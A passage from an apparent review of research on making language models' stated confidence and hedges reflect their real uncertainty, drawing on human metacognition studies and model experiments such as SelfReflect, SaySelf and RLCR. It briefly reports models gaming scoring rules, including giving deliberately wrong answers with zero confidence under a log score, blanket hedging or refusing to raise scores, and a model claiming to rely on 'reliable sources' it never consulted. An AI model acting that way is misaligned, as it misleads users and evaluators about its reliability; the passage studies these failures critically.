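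*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this effect choice blindness and presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. More recent experiments suggest that many people who defend the wrong photograph still remember which one they chose.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, repeated the procedure on a computer with colour photographs. They swapped 8 of 30 choices for each of 41 people and showed each swapped picture for five seconds before asking for an explanation. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the manipulation and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84% of the swaps, including more than four in five of those they had not mentioned. They rarely mistook an unchanged pair for a swapped one.

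Ten of the 41 had not mentioned a swap. Nine of these ten later said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had explained the wrong picture as though they had chosen it. Those explanations were false, but the people who gave them knew they had chosen a different picture. They were going along with the task, so they were not confabulating.

People's later memory is an imperfect guide to what they noticed at the time. A participant might remember explaining one picture, prefer the other on seeing the pair again, and infer that there had been a swap. But Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils while the pictures were on the screen. Pupils tend to widen with surprise, and they widened more for swapped pictures than for correctly returned ones, even when the participant said nothing about the swap. There were few swaps that participants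 neither mentioned nor later identified, and only 16 of these had usable pupil recordings, too few to tell whether participants had registered them as well.

In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) found a compatible result using ratings. They asked 88 people to rate 20 faces on a ten-point scale and later to justify some of the ratings, three of which the researchers had altered by three points. Participants missed the change on nearly 41% of the altered trials. When the researchers then said that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, participants gave the altered rating on only 3% of trials. Those who missed a change had therefore justified a rating they had not given, even though their original judgement was still available to them.

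A person's self-report can therefore be wrong because they lack the information, or because they have it but give the answer the situation seems to require. Before fine-tuning, Cacioli's Gemma model had information about its likely errors that its stated confidence barely reflected. If the information is already present, training only has to connect it to the model's words, which should be easier than creating it.

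### Reasons for and reasons against

Other studies tested whether examining their reasons makes people's confidence more accurate. In *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants answered two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they were right. Under ordinary instructions, participants in the first experiment gave an average probability of 72.0% and were right 62.9% of the time, an overconfidence of 9.1 percentage points.

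The same people then answered ten more questions, but first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated how strong each reason was. Their overconfidence fell to 2.8 points, because their average confidence fell to 69.7% and their share of correct answers rose to 66.9%. The rise in correct answers was too small to rule out chance.

This left open which reasons had helped. In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer, wrote down reasons, and then stated their confidence. Some gave the best reason for their choice, some gave the best reason against it, and some gave both. For comparison, everyone also answered questions under ordinary instructions. In the table, calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better.

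| Reasons requested | People analysed | Overconfidence without and with reasons (points) | Calibration error without and with reasons | Significant improvement in calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 68 | 9.1, 2.8 | 0.022, 0.005 | Yes |
| One supporting the choice | 66 | 9.8, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 | No |
| One against the choice | 55 | 7.4, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 | Yes |
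| One of each | 68 | 6.7, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 | No |

Writing supporting reasons made almost no difference to people's calibration. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people already think of supporting reasons when judging their confidence, so asking for one adds nothing. The result also counts against the idea that extra effort alone improved calibration, because writing a supporting reason takes effort too.

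The contrast between the last two rows is less secure. Calibration error fell by 0.006 in both, but only the fall with a single contrary reason was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues did find a difference in what people wrote. When people gave one reason of each kind, the contrary reason often qualified the supporting one and was seldom an independent argument. Another 44 people gave a reason for each option before choosing, and their calibration did not improve either.

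In a self-scrutiny narrative, "What supports this?" is most like asking people for reasons for their answer, which did not help. "What else could be true?" is closer to asking for reasons against it, which did help. But Koriat and colleagues always asked for confidence after the reasons, while the Noda passage gives the percentage before the question about alternatives. The pattern would have to put that question first to have any chance of a similar effect.

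Better calibration also did not clearly bring better discrimination. In the first experiment, the measure of how well confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but the change was not statistically significant. Even after people wrote down contrary reasons, the strength of those reasons had almost no relation to their confidence on a particular question. The correlation between confidence and the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer was 0.66, compared with −0.02 for reasons against that answer and zero for reasons in favour of the rejected one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to produce contrary reasons lowered confidence in general, while supporting reasons still determined which answers people were most confident about. A model trained to list alternatives could likewise become more cautious about all its answers without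 learning which ones are more likely to be wrong.

### Training confidence with feedback

Koriat and colleagues changed what people did while answering a question, whereas Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tried to improve people's ability to judge their own accuracy. Their 61 participants decided which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They trained for eight sessions of 270 trials, while the software adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 75% of the time. Participants received points after every 27 trials. For 29 of them, the points depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and for the other 32, on the difficulty they had reached.

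The scoring rule turned the four ratings into probabilities of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and gave each trial the score

S = 1 − (a − p)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability. The score is highest for confident right answers and unconfident wrong ones. After training, the group with feedback on confidence scored higher and the other group scored lower. The improvement also appeared on a memory test that the participants had not trained on.

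A person's score can rise without any improvement in self-knowledge. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time and rates every answer 2. Their average score is 1 − (0.75 × 4/9 + 0.25 × 1/9), or about 0.64. If they rate every answer 3 instead, the score rises to about 0.81. In both cases, the ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With only two images to choose from, even a guess is right half the time, so a rating of 1 or 2 never beats a rating of 3 on average unless the participant thinks their answer is probably wrong. The scoring rule therefore gave people an incentive to raise their confidence ratings overall, and they did so in the first training session.

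Carpenter and colleagues therefore also measured metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones after allowing for how well the person performs the task. Efficiency rose more gradually over the eight sessions, and only in the group with feedback on confidence. In simulations, artificially raising the participants' original ratings improved the calibration score but reduced efficiency, so a general rise in confidence did not explain the whole result. Their data were inconclusive about whether the gain in efficiency carried over to memory.

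Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, traced the result to two flaws in the experiment. Their preregistration, *Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, identified these as inconsistent instructions and problems in how participants were rewarded. They ran a similar experiment that rewarded every session and gave instructions that matched the scoring. They found moderate evidence that training had no effect on metacognition, and called the earlier claims premature. Because the new experiment also differed in other details, it cannot prove that the original gain came entirely from the flaws, but it removes the main reason for thinking that such feedback teaches people to discriminate.

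The question is still open for other kinds of practice. *Cognitive training increases sensitivity to internal uncertainty during decision-making* reports a benefit from three sessions in which two groups of 34 people judged the direction of moving dots. But even in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, the feedback depended on each participant's own answers, and a model that learns from generic labels gets no such feedback.

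### From people to models

The methods of the human studies are the safest part to apply to models. For example, an experimenter can replace a model's answer and see whether the model defends the replacement. An experimenter can also question one model repeatedly to measure how a detail in the prompt affects its answers, because the model starts each new conversation afresh. Nisbett and Wilson could not do this with people, who remember the questions they have answered, so they had to average over different individuals.

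The findings themselves are a less reliable guide to models. Models may not share people's failures to report the causes of their choices, or have any equivalent of people's knowledge of their own feelings. Language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, which is some reason to expect them to invent similar explanations, as Comșa and Shanahan's poem-writing model did. But similar wording can have different causes. Grassi and colleagues' participants kept quiet about swaps because they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, whereas a model might defend a substituted answer because its training favoured text that agrees with what came before.

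The largest difference is where the doubts come from. Koriat and colleagues' participants had to search their own memories for a reason against their answer, and many found it difficult. Of the 66 people who had to give only a contrary reason, 11 wrote mostly or entirely supporting ones. That difficulty may be informative, since someone who looks hard for an objection and finds none has grounds for more confidence. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed pattern teaches a model to fill in the line about alternatives every time, whether or not its answers ever vary.

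## Training models to describe their doubt in words

A developer can make the line about alternatives less automatic by basing it on the answers the model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. Several groups have trained models on text of this kind. Some of it only adds a hedge such as "likely" to an answer, and some also describes the other answers the model might give. The trained models place hedges fairly well on new questions, but they have not yet learned to list the right alternatives.

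### Scoring a summary with missing words

To check a list of alternatives, researchers have to compare one sentence with a whole distribution of answers. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, a revised version of *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, start from the idea that an ideal summary is as useful as the answers themselves for predicting what the model will answer next:

I(A₁, …, A_N ; B) = I(S ; B)

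A₁ to A_N are sampled answers, B is a further answer from the same model, S is the summary, and I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. They prove that, under mild conditions, a summary meets this standard exactly when it supports the same predictions as the sampled answers about any missing word in B. Their test follows from this:

1. Sample 50 answers to a question from the model, and obtain its summary of what it might answer.
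2. Sample a further answer and blank out one word, such as the age in "Noda was __ at the time".
3. Show a separate judge model the question and the summary, and record the probability it gives to each possible missing word.
4. Show the judge the question and the 50 answers instead, and record the probabilities again.
5. Measure how much probability would have to move to turn one set into the other.

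Kirchhof and colleagues repeat this for the words in 50 more answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset, skipping words such as "the". The score is the average distance multiplied by 1,000, and lower scores are better.

The Noda question shows what the metric rewards. The table below covers only the blank for Noda's age and assumes that the judge takes every summary at face value. It gives the probability that would have to move for a model that answers 20, 19 and 22 in the ratio 7:2:1, and for one that always answers 20.

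| Summary | Judge's probabilities after reading it | Distance if answers split 7-2-1 | Distance if the answer is always 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was 20. | 20: 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Probably 20, perhaps 19, less likely 22. | 20: 0.7, 19: 0.2, 22: 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Probably 20, perhaps 17 or 25. | 20: 0.7, 17: 0.15, 25: 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A model that lists plausible ages it would never give as answers does no better than one that states a single age, and it does worse when its answers agree.

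Kirchhof and colleagues checked the metric against summaries of known quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, wrote complete summaries of sampled answers and versions that left out some possibilities or details. The metric gave the complete summary a better score in 93.2% of pairs, whereas a language model rating the summaries directly rated the complete one better in only 47.3%. On another 200 questions, the metric agreed with the majority of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another. The metric doesn't penalise length, so a model could probably score very well by pasting 50 answers together.

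### What models list when asked

Before training anything, Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 existing models on general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Their baseline was the greedy answer, which a model produces by always picking the most likely next token, without a summary. They compared it with summaries of the possible answers that the model wrote when asked directly, when asked to reason about the possibilities first (a chain of thought), and after seeing 20 of its own sampled answers.

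| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | Chain of thought, then summary | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

No method that produced a summary in one pass reliably beat the greedy answer. A few models, most of them small, improved on it by a point or two. Four models trained to reason at length did 1 to 12 points worse than the greedy answer when they reasoned before summarising. When shown 20 sampled answers, all the other models except the smallest (half a billion parameters) improved their scores by 4 to 8 points.

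Qwen2.5 72B summarised its own sampled answers almost as well as people did, scoring 88 to their 90 on the same questions. The difficulty is that models lack a way to find out in a single pass which answers they would give.

The greedy answer has an advantage in this comparison because it is the best possible summary when a model always gives the same answer to a question, as Qwen2.5 72B did for half of them. This cannot fully explain the result, because on SimpleQA the model did so for only 18% of questions, and its chain-of-thought summaries still scored 100, against 95 for the greedy answer. Many of the alternatives must have been answers the model rarely or never gave, as in the last row of the Noda table.

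Kirchhof and colleagues then tested whether Qwen2.5 72B at least listed alternatives when its answers varied. For 500 questions from each dataset, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the sampled answers essentially agreed and whether the chain-of-thought summary mentioned more than one option. The answers agreed and the summary gave one option in 18% of all cases, and they agreed but the summary gave several in 36%. The answers varied but the summary gave one option in 7%, and they varied and the summary gave several in 39%. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the summaries express certainty or doubt almost independently of the answers. Their figures do show a weak link, since the summary gave several options in about 67% of the cases where the answers agreed and about 85% of those where they varied.

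| Questions | Summaries with several options when answers agree | Summaries with several options when answers vary | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 85% | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 58% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Natural Questions | 71% | 80% | 0.54 |
| SimpleQA | 91% | 88% | 0.49 |

AUROC here measures how well a yes-or-no signal, whether the model lists several options, predicts that its answers vary. Some of the overall link comes from differences between datasets, since the model listed options most often on SimpleQA, where its answers also varied most. There was no sign of a link within SimpleQA. A model that lists more options whenever a question looks obscure could produce this pattern without using its own uncertainty.

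Any alternatives also count in the model's favor in these figures, whether or not the model would have given them as answers. Asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, Qwen2.5 72B wrote in its summary that the most likely date was 16 July 1679, with 15 August 1679 as another possibility. Ten sampled answers gave ten different dates, none of them in 1679. This counts as a match because both the summary and the answers express doubt.

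The model also made the opposite error, expressing doubt that its samples did not show. When asked for the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, it answered 1988 in all ten samples. Its summary said that 1986 was also possible and justified 1988 as the year "most commonly cited in reliable sources", though the model had consulted no sources.

### Training on faithful summaries

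Since models could write good summaries of answers they had seen, Kirchhof and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3 8B to write such summaries without seeing the answers. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 summaries of sampled answers, with questions from either Natural Questions or TriviaQA. They then tested it on the training questions, on new questions from the same dataset, and on the other dataset.

| Training questions | Test questions | Before training | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
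|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | The same ones | 93 | 90 | 87 |
| Natural Questions | New Natural Questions | 94 | 92 | 93 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| TriviaQA | The same ones | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | New TriviaQA | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 94 | 92 | 94 |

The model kept improving on questions it had trained on, but not on new ones. Kirchhof and colleagues infer that it memorised individual summaries and learned their style without learning a general way to consult its own answer distribution. They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one text over another, in this case the summary over the greedy answer. On its own, this improved scores by at most a point and worsened them in most settings.

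Memorisation doesn't explain the results after five epochs. Scores on new questions had improved by 2 points for Natural Questions and worsened by 1 for TriviaQA, whichever dataset supplied the training summaries. If Qwen3 8B, like Qwen2.5 72B, varies its answers more often on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, a general increase in hedging would have this effect, because mentioning more alternatives would help on Natural Questions and hurt on TriviaQA. The small improvement on new questions would then come from a change in style that suits one dataset better than the other.

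This is the closest published test of the line "What else could be true?", and its training text was about as faithful as current methods allow. But it covered only one model of modest size, and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A larger model or more varied training questions might give better results.

### Reasons written from a hundred answers

*SaySelf* trained models to explain their doubt before rating their confidence, and reported much better results. The training data came from 90,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered each question 100 times. Software grouped similar responses and kept one from each group. GPT-4 read these responses, with their frequencies, and wrote one to three sentences in the first person on why the model was uncertain. Each training example consisted of a correct response,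 GPT-4's explanation, and a confidence from 1 to 10 based on how many of the 100 responses fell in the same group as the correct one.

The example that the researchers gave GPT-4 shows a difficulty with these labels. The question is about an actress in the film *Sky High*. The model gave the correct answer, Kelly Preston, in only 6% of its responses, and Kristen Bell in 33%, so the explanation expresses doubt about Preston and gives Bell a high probability. A model trained on this passage learns to answer "Preston" as well as to doubt it, so the training may change the distribution that the explanation describes. GPT-4 also had the correct answer. It was instructed not to reveal it, but its explanations could still contain hints about the truth that did not come from the uncertainty of the model being described.

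After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. The table shows how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The training questions came only from HotpotQA.

| Version of Mistral-7B | AUROC on HotpotQA | AUROC on five other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for a confidence score | 0.32 | 0.52–0.57 |
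| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.65 | 0.57–0.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.72 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Full training without the explanations | 0.49 | 0.46–0.50 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone produced a modest gain outside HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, it did no better than asking the untrained model whether its answer was correct, which scored 0.66. Much of the final performance came from reinforcement learning, which used the correct answers again.

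Without the explanations, the model's confidence seems not to have distinguished right answers from wrong ones at all, which suggests that the explanations contributed a great deal. The model writes the explanation before the number, so if it has just written that another actress is more likely, it can use this when choosing its confidence. But the version without explanations was suspiciously weak, performing worse than a version that learned only to give correct answers and far worse than Cacioli's Gemma model, which also learned confidence labels without explanations. The researchers also didn't test a version with explanations of the same length taken from other questions, so it is unclear whether the content of the explanations mattered or only the additional text.

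*SaySelf* also reports a lower calibration error, but its formula averages the gap between the stated confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence would have an error of 0.42. Always stating 100% would lower its error to 0.30. The formula can therefore favour overconfidence, so AUROC is the safer guide.

To test whether the explanations were faithful, the researchers sampled new responses from the model and asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 10 how well each explanation described the inconsistencies among those responses. The trained model's explanations averaged 8.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 6.5 for the untrained model's. On the other datasets, the difference ranged from a gain of 1.6 to a loss of 0.4. GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.89.

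This is some evidence of faithfulness, though the test had two weaknesses. It used 100 questions per dataset and prioritized those with several distinct responses, so it would seldom include explanations that invent doubt where a model always gives the same answer. That was the most common error in the summaries by Qwen2.5 72B. The ratings may also be too coarse. Kirchhof and colleagues adapted the same kind of rating prompt for their comparison, and it was the method that picked the complete summary in only 47.3% of pairs. Their judge was much smaller than GPT-4, though, so the original ratings may have been more sensitive.

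### Phrases chosen by consistency

Eikema and colleagues trained models to express doubt with one of nine phrases, chosen by how often the model's answers agreed, rather than with a list or an explanation. They trained on questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, and tested on new PopQA questions and two datasets not used in training.

They grouped answers into ten bands by the model's confidence and averaged the faithfulness score (1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence) within each band. The final score is the average of the ten bands. OLMo2 13B, an open model, gave these results:

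| Version of OLMo2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Untrained, asked to express uncertainty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained with a phrase after the answer | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Trained with a hedge worked into the sentence | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for hedging that is unrelated to confidence. That is right for a model that never hedges, but a model that calls every answer "possible" would score about 0.75 without distinguishing any answer from any other. Its decisiveness would always be about 0.5, which differs from its confidence by about 0.25 on average across ten confidence bands from 0 to 1. Much of the improvement from 0.52 could in principle have come from hedging every answer equally.

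The trained model did not do that. On PopQA, the version with hedges in the sentence called 54% of its greedy answers "impossible" or "almost impossible" and fewer than 2% "certain". Hedges with those frequencies but no relation to confidence would score about 0.63, counting each phrase at the middle of its range. The actual score was 0.78, so the hedges are linked to the model's uncertainty. For phrases placed after the answer, the same calculation also gives about 0.63, and the actual score was 0.73.

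The hedges also differed between answers to the same question. Asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the trained model called Woody Allen "very likely" in several samples, but when it named Hartman Genus, it called the answer "almost impossible". A rule based only on how hard the question looks would give both answers the same hedge. However, an outside observer who saw the answers could also have judged one more plausible than the other. Eikema and colleagues did not compare the model with such an observer or train on shuffled hedges, so their results support faithfulness but leave open whether the reports are grounded.

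They suggest that hedges inside the sentence worked better because they sound more natural and are easier to learn. Word order may also have helped, since these hedges open the sentence in their examples, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*", so the model can generate a name that fits the hedge it has already written.

The training reduced accuracy modestly, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points depending on the dataset and the version, and the distribution of answers stayed close to the original. Hedges inside the sentence reduced faithfulness most on questions where the model was confident, because it now hedged answers that it gave consistently. Some replies also read oddly. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley, which is faithful to its uncertainty but does little to answer the question.

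Liu and colleagues object that training on such simple sentence templates limits generalisation and makes the language repetitive. The scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA show some generalisation, but only between datasets of short factual questions. A different set of nine phrases worked about as well, scoring 0.80 on PopQA, so the result does not depend on one choice of words.

Training on more varied wording gave less consistent results. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on hedged sentences written by commercial models and measured how well its hedges separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, which supplied no training questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, which did. Instructing the model before fine-tuning to hedge when unsure gave 0.66 on SimpleQA. Part of any gain may come from refusals. The training sentences for the highest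 level of doubt decline to answer, and Tao and colleagues count a refusal as zero confidence. A refusal can hardly be graded correct, so a model can raise its score by refusing more of the questions it would have got wrong, even if the hedges in its other answers are no more informative.

### Why hedges may transfer when lists do not

Choosing a suitable hedge requires a model to learn much less than listing alternative answers does. In Eikema and colleagues' experiment, the model chose among nine phrases, and a rule such as "doubt answers about obscure people" would often lead it to a suitable one on a new question. Such a rule cannot produce the ages 19 and 22 for Ken Noda, which a model can find only by drawing on what it, or a similar model, would have answered. An accurate list of alternatives would therefore be much stronger evidence than a suitable hedge that the model is using its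 internal uncertainty.

The experiments also differed in ways unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Eikema and colleagues trained on about 56,500 texts, while Kirchhof and colleagues used 10,000. The larger set contained ten answers to each question, each with its own hedge, so the training covered the model's whole distribution of answers. The groups also used different models and metrics, and neither measured its results with the other's method. A hedge with the right strength could still score poorly on the missing-word test, because it would indicate the model's doubt to the judge but not the other answers the model might give.

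### Does reflective text bring out an existing ability?

Some proponents of self-scrutiny training expect generic text to be enough. They suggest that models have already learned from human writing to check, qualify and correct what they say, and that training on dialogues that show these habits makes models use them more often. In such a dialogue, a trainer might rephrase a question misleadingly, add new evidence or ask for more precision than the facts allow, while the trainee holds to its answer, revises it or admits doubt. On this view, the dialogues need no explicit rules or measurements of the model, because they strengthen habits the model already has.

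The effects of simple instructions give the proposal some support. Tao and colleagues found that asking Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when uncertain raised the AUROC of its hedges on SimpleQA from 0.62 to 0.82 without any additional training. The model must already have been able to tell many of its likely errors from its likely successes, even if only from how the question looked. But the effect varied greatly between models, and GPT-5's AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53.

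For lists of alternatives, the evidence points the other way. Kirchhof and colleagues used a chain-of-thought prompt that asks a model to reflect on whether there are several possible answers and how likely each one is, which is close to what a reflective dialogue demonstrates. Most models gave less faithful summaries with this prompt than when asked directly. If the models had a latent ability to describe their own distributions, neither this prompt nor 10,000 examples of good summaries brought it out.

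Proponents also need a test that can distinguish self-regulation from imitation. Measuring whether a model keeps its answer when a user presses it to change is not enough, because a model can hold firmly to an answer that it would give only three times in ten, or revise one that it gives every time. In many of the dialogues, the trainer's words also cue the response. The trainee revises after new evidence and qualifies its answer after an ambiguous question. A model can learn to follow those cues regardless of its own uncertainty. To show that the dialogues teach more than this, an experimenter would have to compare the doubt that the model expresses with its answer distribution, on questions where nothing in the conversation indicates how much doubt is appropriate.

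No published experiment appears to compare generic and own-answer labels directly. Such an experiment would train copies of one model on narratives with the same questions, answers, fixed pattern and overall amount of doubt, and vary only whether the doubt came from the model's own answers. Cacioli's shuffled labels come close, but they were confidence figures without a narrative. *SaySelf* removed the explanations instead of replacing them with generic ones. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on each other's results as well as their own, but those labels recorded whether answers were right, not how much they varied.

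It would be useful to also train a copy of the model on narratives in which the doubt came from a different model's repeated answers. This doubt would still reflect how hard each question is for models in general, but nothing specific to the model being trained. The results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the best test questions would be those on which the two models differ, here because one answers consistently and the other does not.

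## Training models to state a confidence that is scored

A developer can let the model choose a confidence figure, such as "about 70 per cent", and then score it, instead of writing the figure into the training text. The developer has to choose a scoring rule. Some rules compare the figure with whether the answer was right, and others with how consistently the model gives that answer.

### Why an honest figure earns the most

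Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of its uncertainty, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then receives the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, the same penalty that Carpenter and colleagues applied to their participants' ratings. Suppose the model is right in 70% of the cases that look alike to it. The average penalty is then

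Stating 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21  
Stating 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

Stating any figure q other than 0.7 adds (q − 0.7)² to the minimum expected penalty of 0.21, so the honest figure is the best one. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The reward must also keep the model from giving bad answers on purpose, since it is easy to be well calibrated about an answer that is certainly wrong. With the Brier score, an honest model with a probability p of being right gets an average reward of p², so a likelier answer always gets a higher reward. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, does not guarantee this. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest model with a 20% chance of being right would get about −0.30 on average, but it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen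 in a toy task where a model had to predict the next draw from a five-way lottery. The version trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic version did not do this on ordinary questions.

The RLCR reward has no term for the model's answer distribution. A model can raise its reward by using any information that helps it predict its errors, including the wording of the question, the plausibility of the answer and its own internal uncertainty.

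### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They trained another copy with a reward for right answers only, and a classifier of the same size to read that copy's solutions and predict which were right. They tested the models on HotpotQA questions with no paragraphs missing and on six datasets of general knowledge, science and mathematics. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten bands by confidence.

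| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same answers, confidence from the classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

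The model rewarded only for right answers was nearly always highly confident, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The RLCR model's confidence was much less well calibrated on the other datasets than on HotpotQA, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well. That ability counts against the hypothesis that the model learned only the usual wording, because a number learned as part of a phrase would not distinguish right from wrong answers on new subjects.

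It is weaker evidence that the stated confidence comes from internal uncertainty. Before stating a confidence, the model can read its own reasoning and answer, and the classifier can also read the reasoning and answer it judges. The classifier did worse on unfamiliar subjects, but it judged a different model's solutions, so the comparison does not establish that the model has privileged access to its own uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the classifier did better than RLCR on mathematics (0.78 against 0.67) and worse on other subjects (0.55 against 0.60).

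A further check used the fact that only one answer to a question can be right. If a model gives 20, 19 and 22 as Noda's age on different attempts, its average confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 100%. On HotpotQA, the totals for the RLCR model were close to 100%. To achieve this, a rule that set confidence from the question alone would have to anticipate how many different answers the model gives. On unfamiliar datasets, the totals were often above 100%, though closer to it than those of the model rewarded only for right answers.

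Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is equivalent to the RLCR reward. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. They also examined which confidence figures the model's layers favoured before it wrote one. Before training, these figures were high for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted many wrong answers to low figures, while internal representations otherwise changed little. Guo and colleagues infer that training sharpened a signal the model already had, which supports the hypothesis that stated doubt tracks internal uncertainty.

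In a second experiment, the model was trained to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The rewards were 5 for a right answer without a marker, 3.5 for a right answer with one, 0 for a wrong answer with one and −2 for a wrong answer without one. Under these rewards, adding a marker earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. The trained model was right only 28.5% of the time, so marking every answer would have earned more than marking none, even if the model could not tell which answers were wrong.

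### What the written analysis adds

RLCR has the model write an analysis before stating its confidence. To see how much this self-scrutiny contributes, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, and asked the model rewarded only for right answers to write one.

| Training | Analysis written? | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
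| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Right answers only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Right answers only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Scoring the model's confidence during training made far more difference than having it write an analysis of its uncertainty. Without that training, writing the analysis left the model almost as overconfident as before, as the wording hypothesis predicts. The analysis did help the RLCR model a little, but it is unclear why. That model had been trained to write an analysis, so answering without one was unfamiliar. The analysis also made responses about 2.2 times as long on HotpotQA and 1.7 times as long on the other datasets, and the extra computation could have helped regardless of what the analysis contained.

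In a second test, Damani and colleagues checked whether the analysis contains useful information by training classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. They trained some on RLCR responses that included the analysis but not the confidence figure, and others on responses from the model rewarded only for right answers, which contained no analysis. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better with the analysis. At 7 billion parameters there was hardly any difference, apparently because a more capable classifier could find the same signs of error in the solution. The analysis therefore contains useful information, but there is no sign that it reveals anything about the model that a good reader could not work out from its solution.

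The mathematics experiment comes closest to testing generic labels combined with a score. Before RLCR, one version of the model learned from the 500 first-person checks written by DeepSeek-R1. Its AUROC was 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on other subjects, compared with 0.67 and 0.60 without this step. A plausible explanation is that the model learned from DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations to look for errors, and from the score how much each kind of error should lower its confidence. However, accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model had begun to put stray numbers in its answers to non-mathematical questions, and adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

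### Scoring all the possible figures at once

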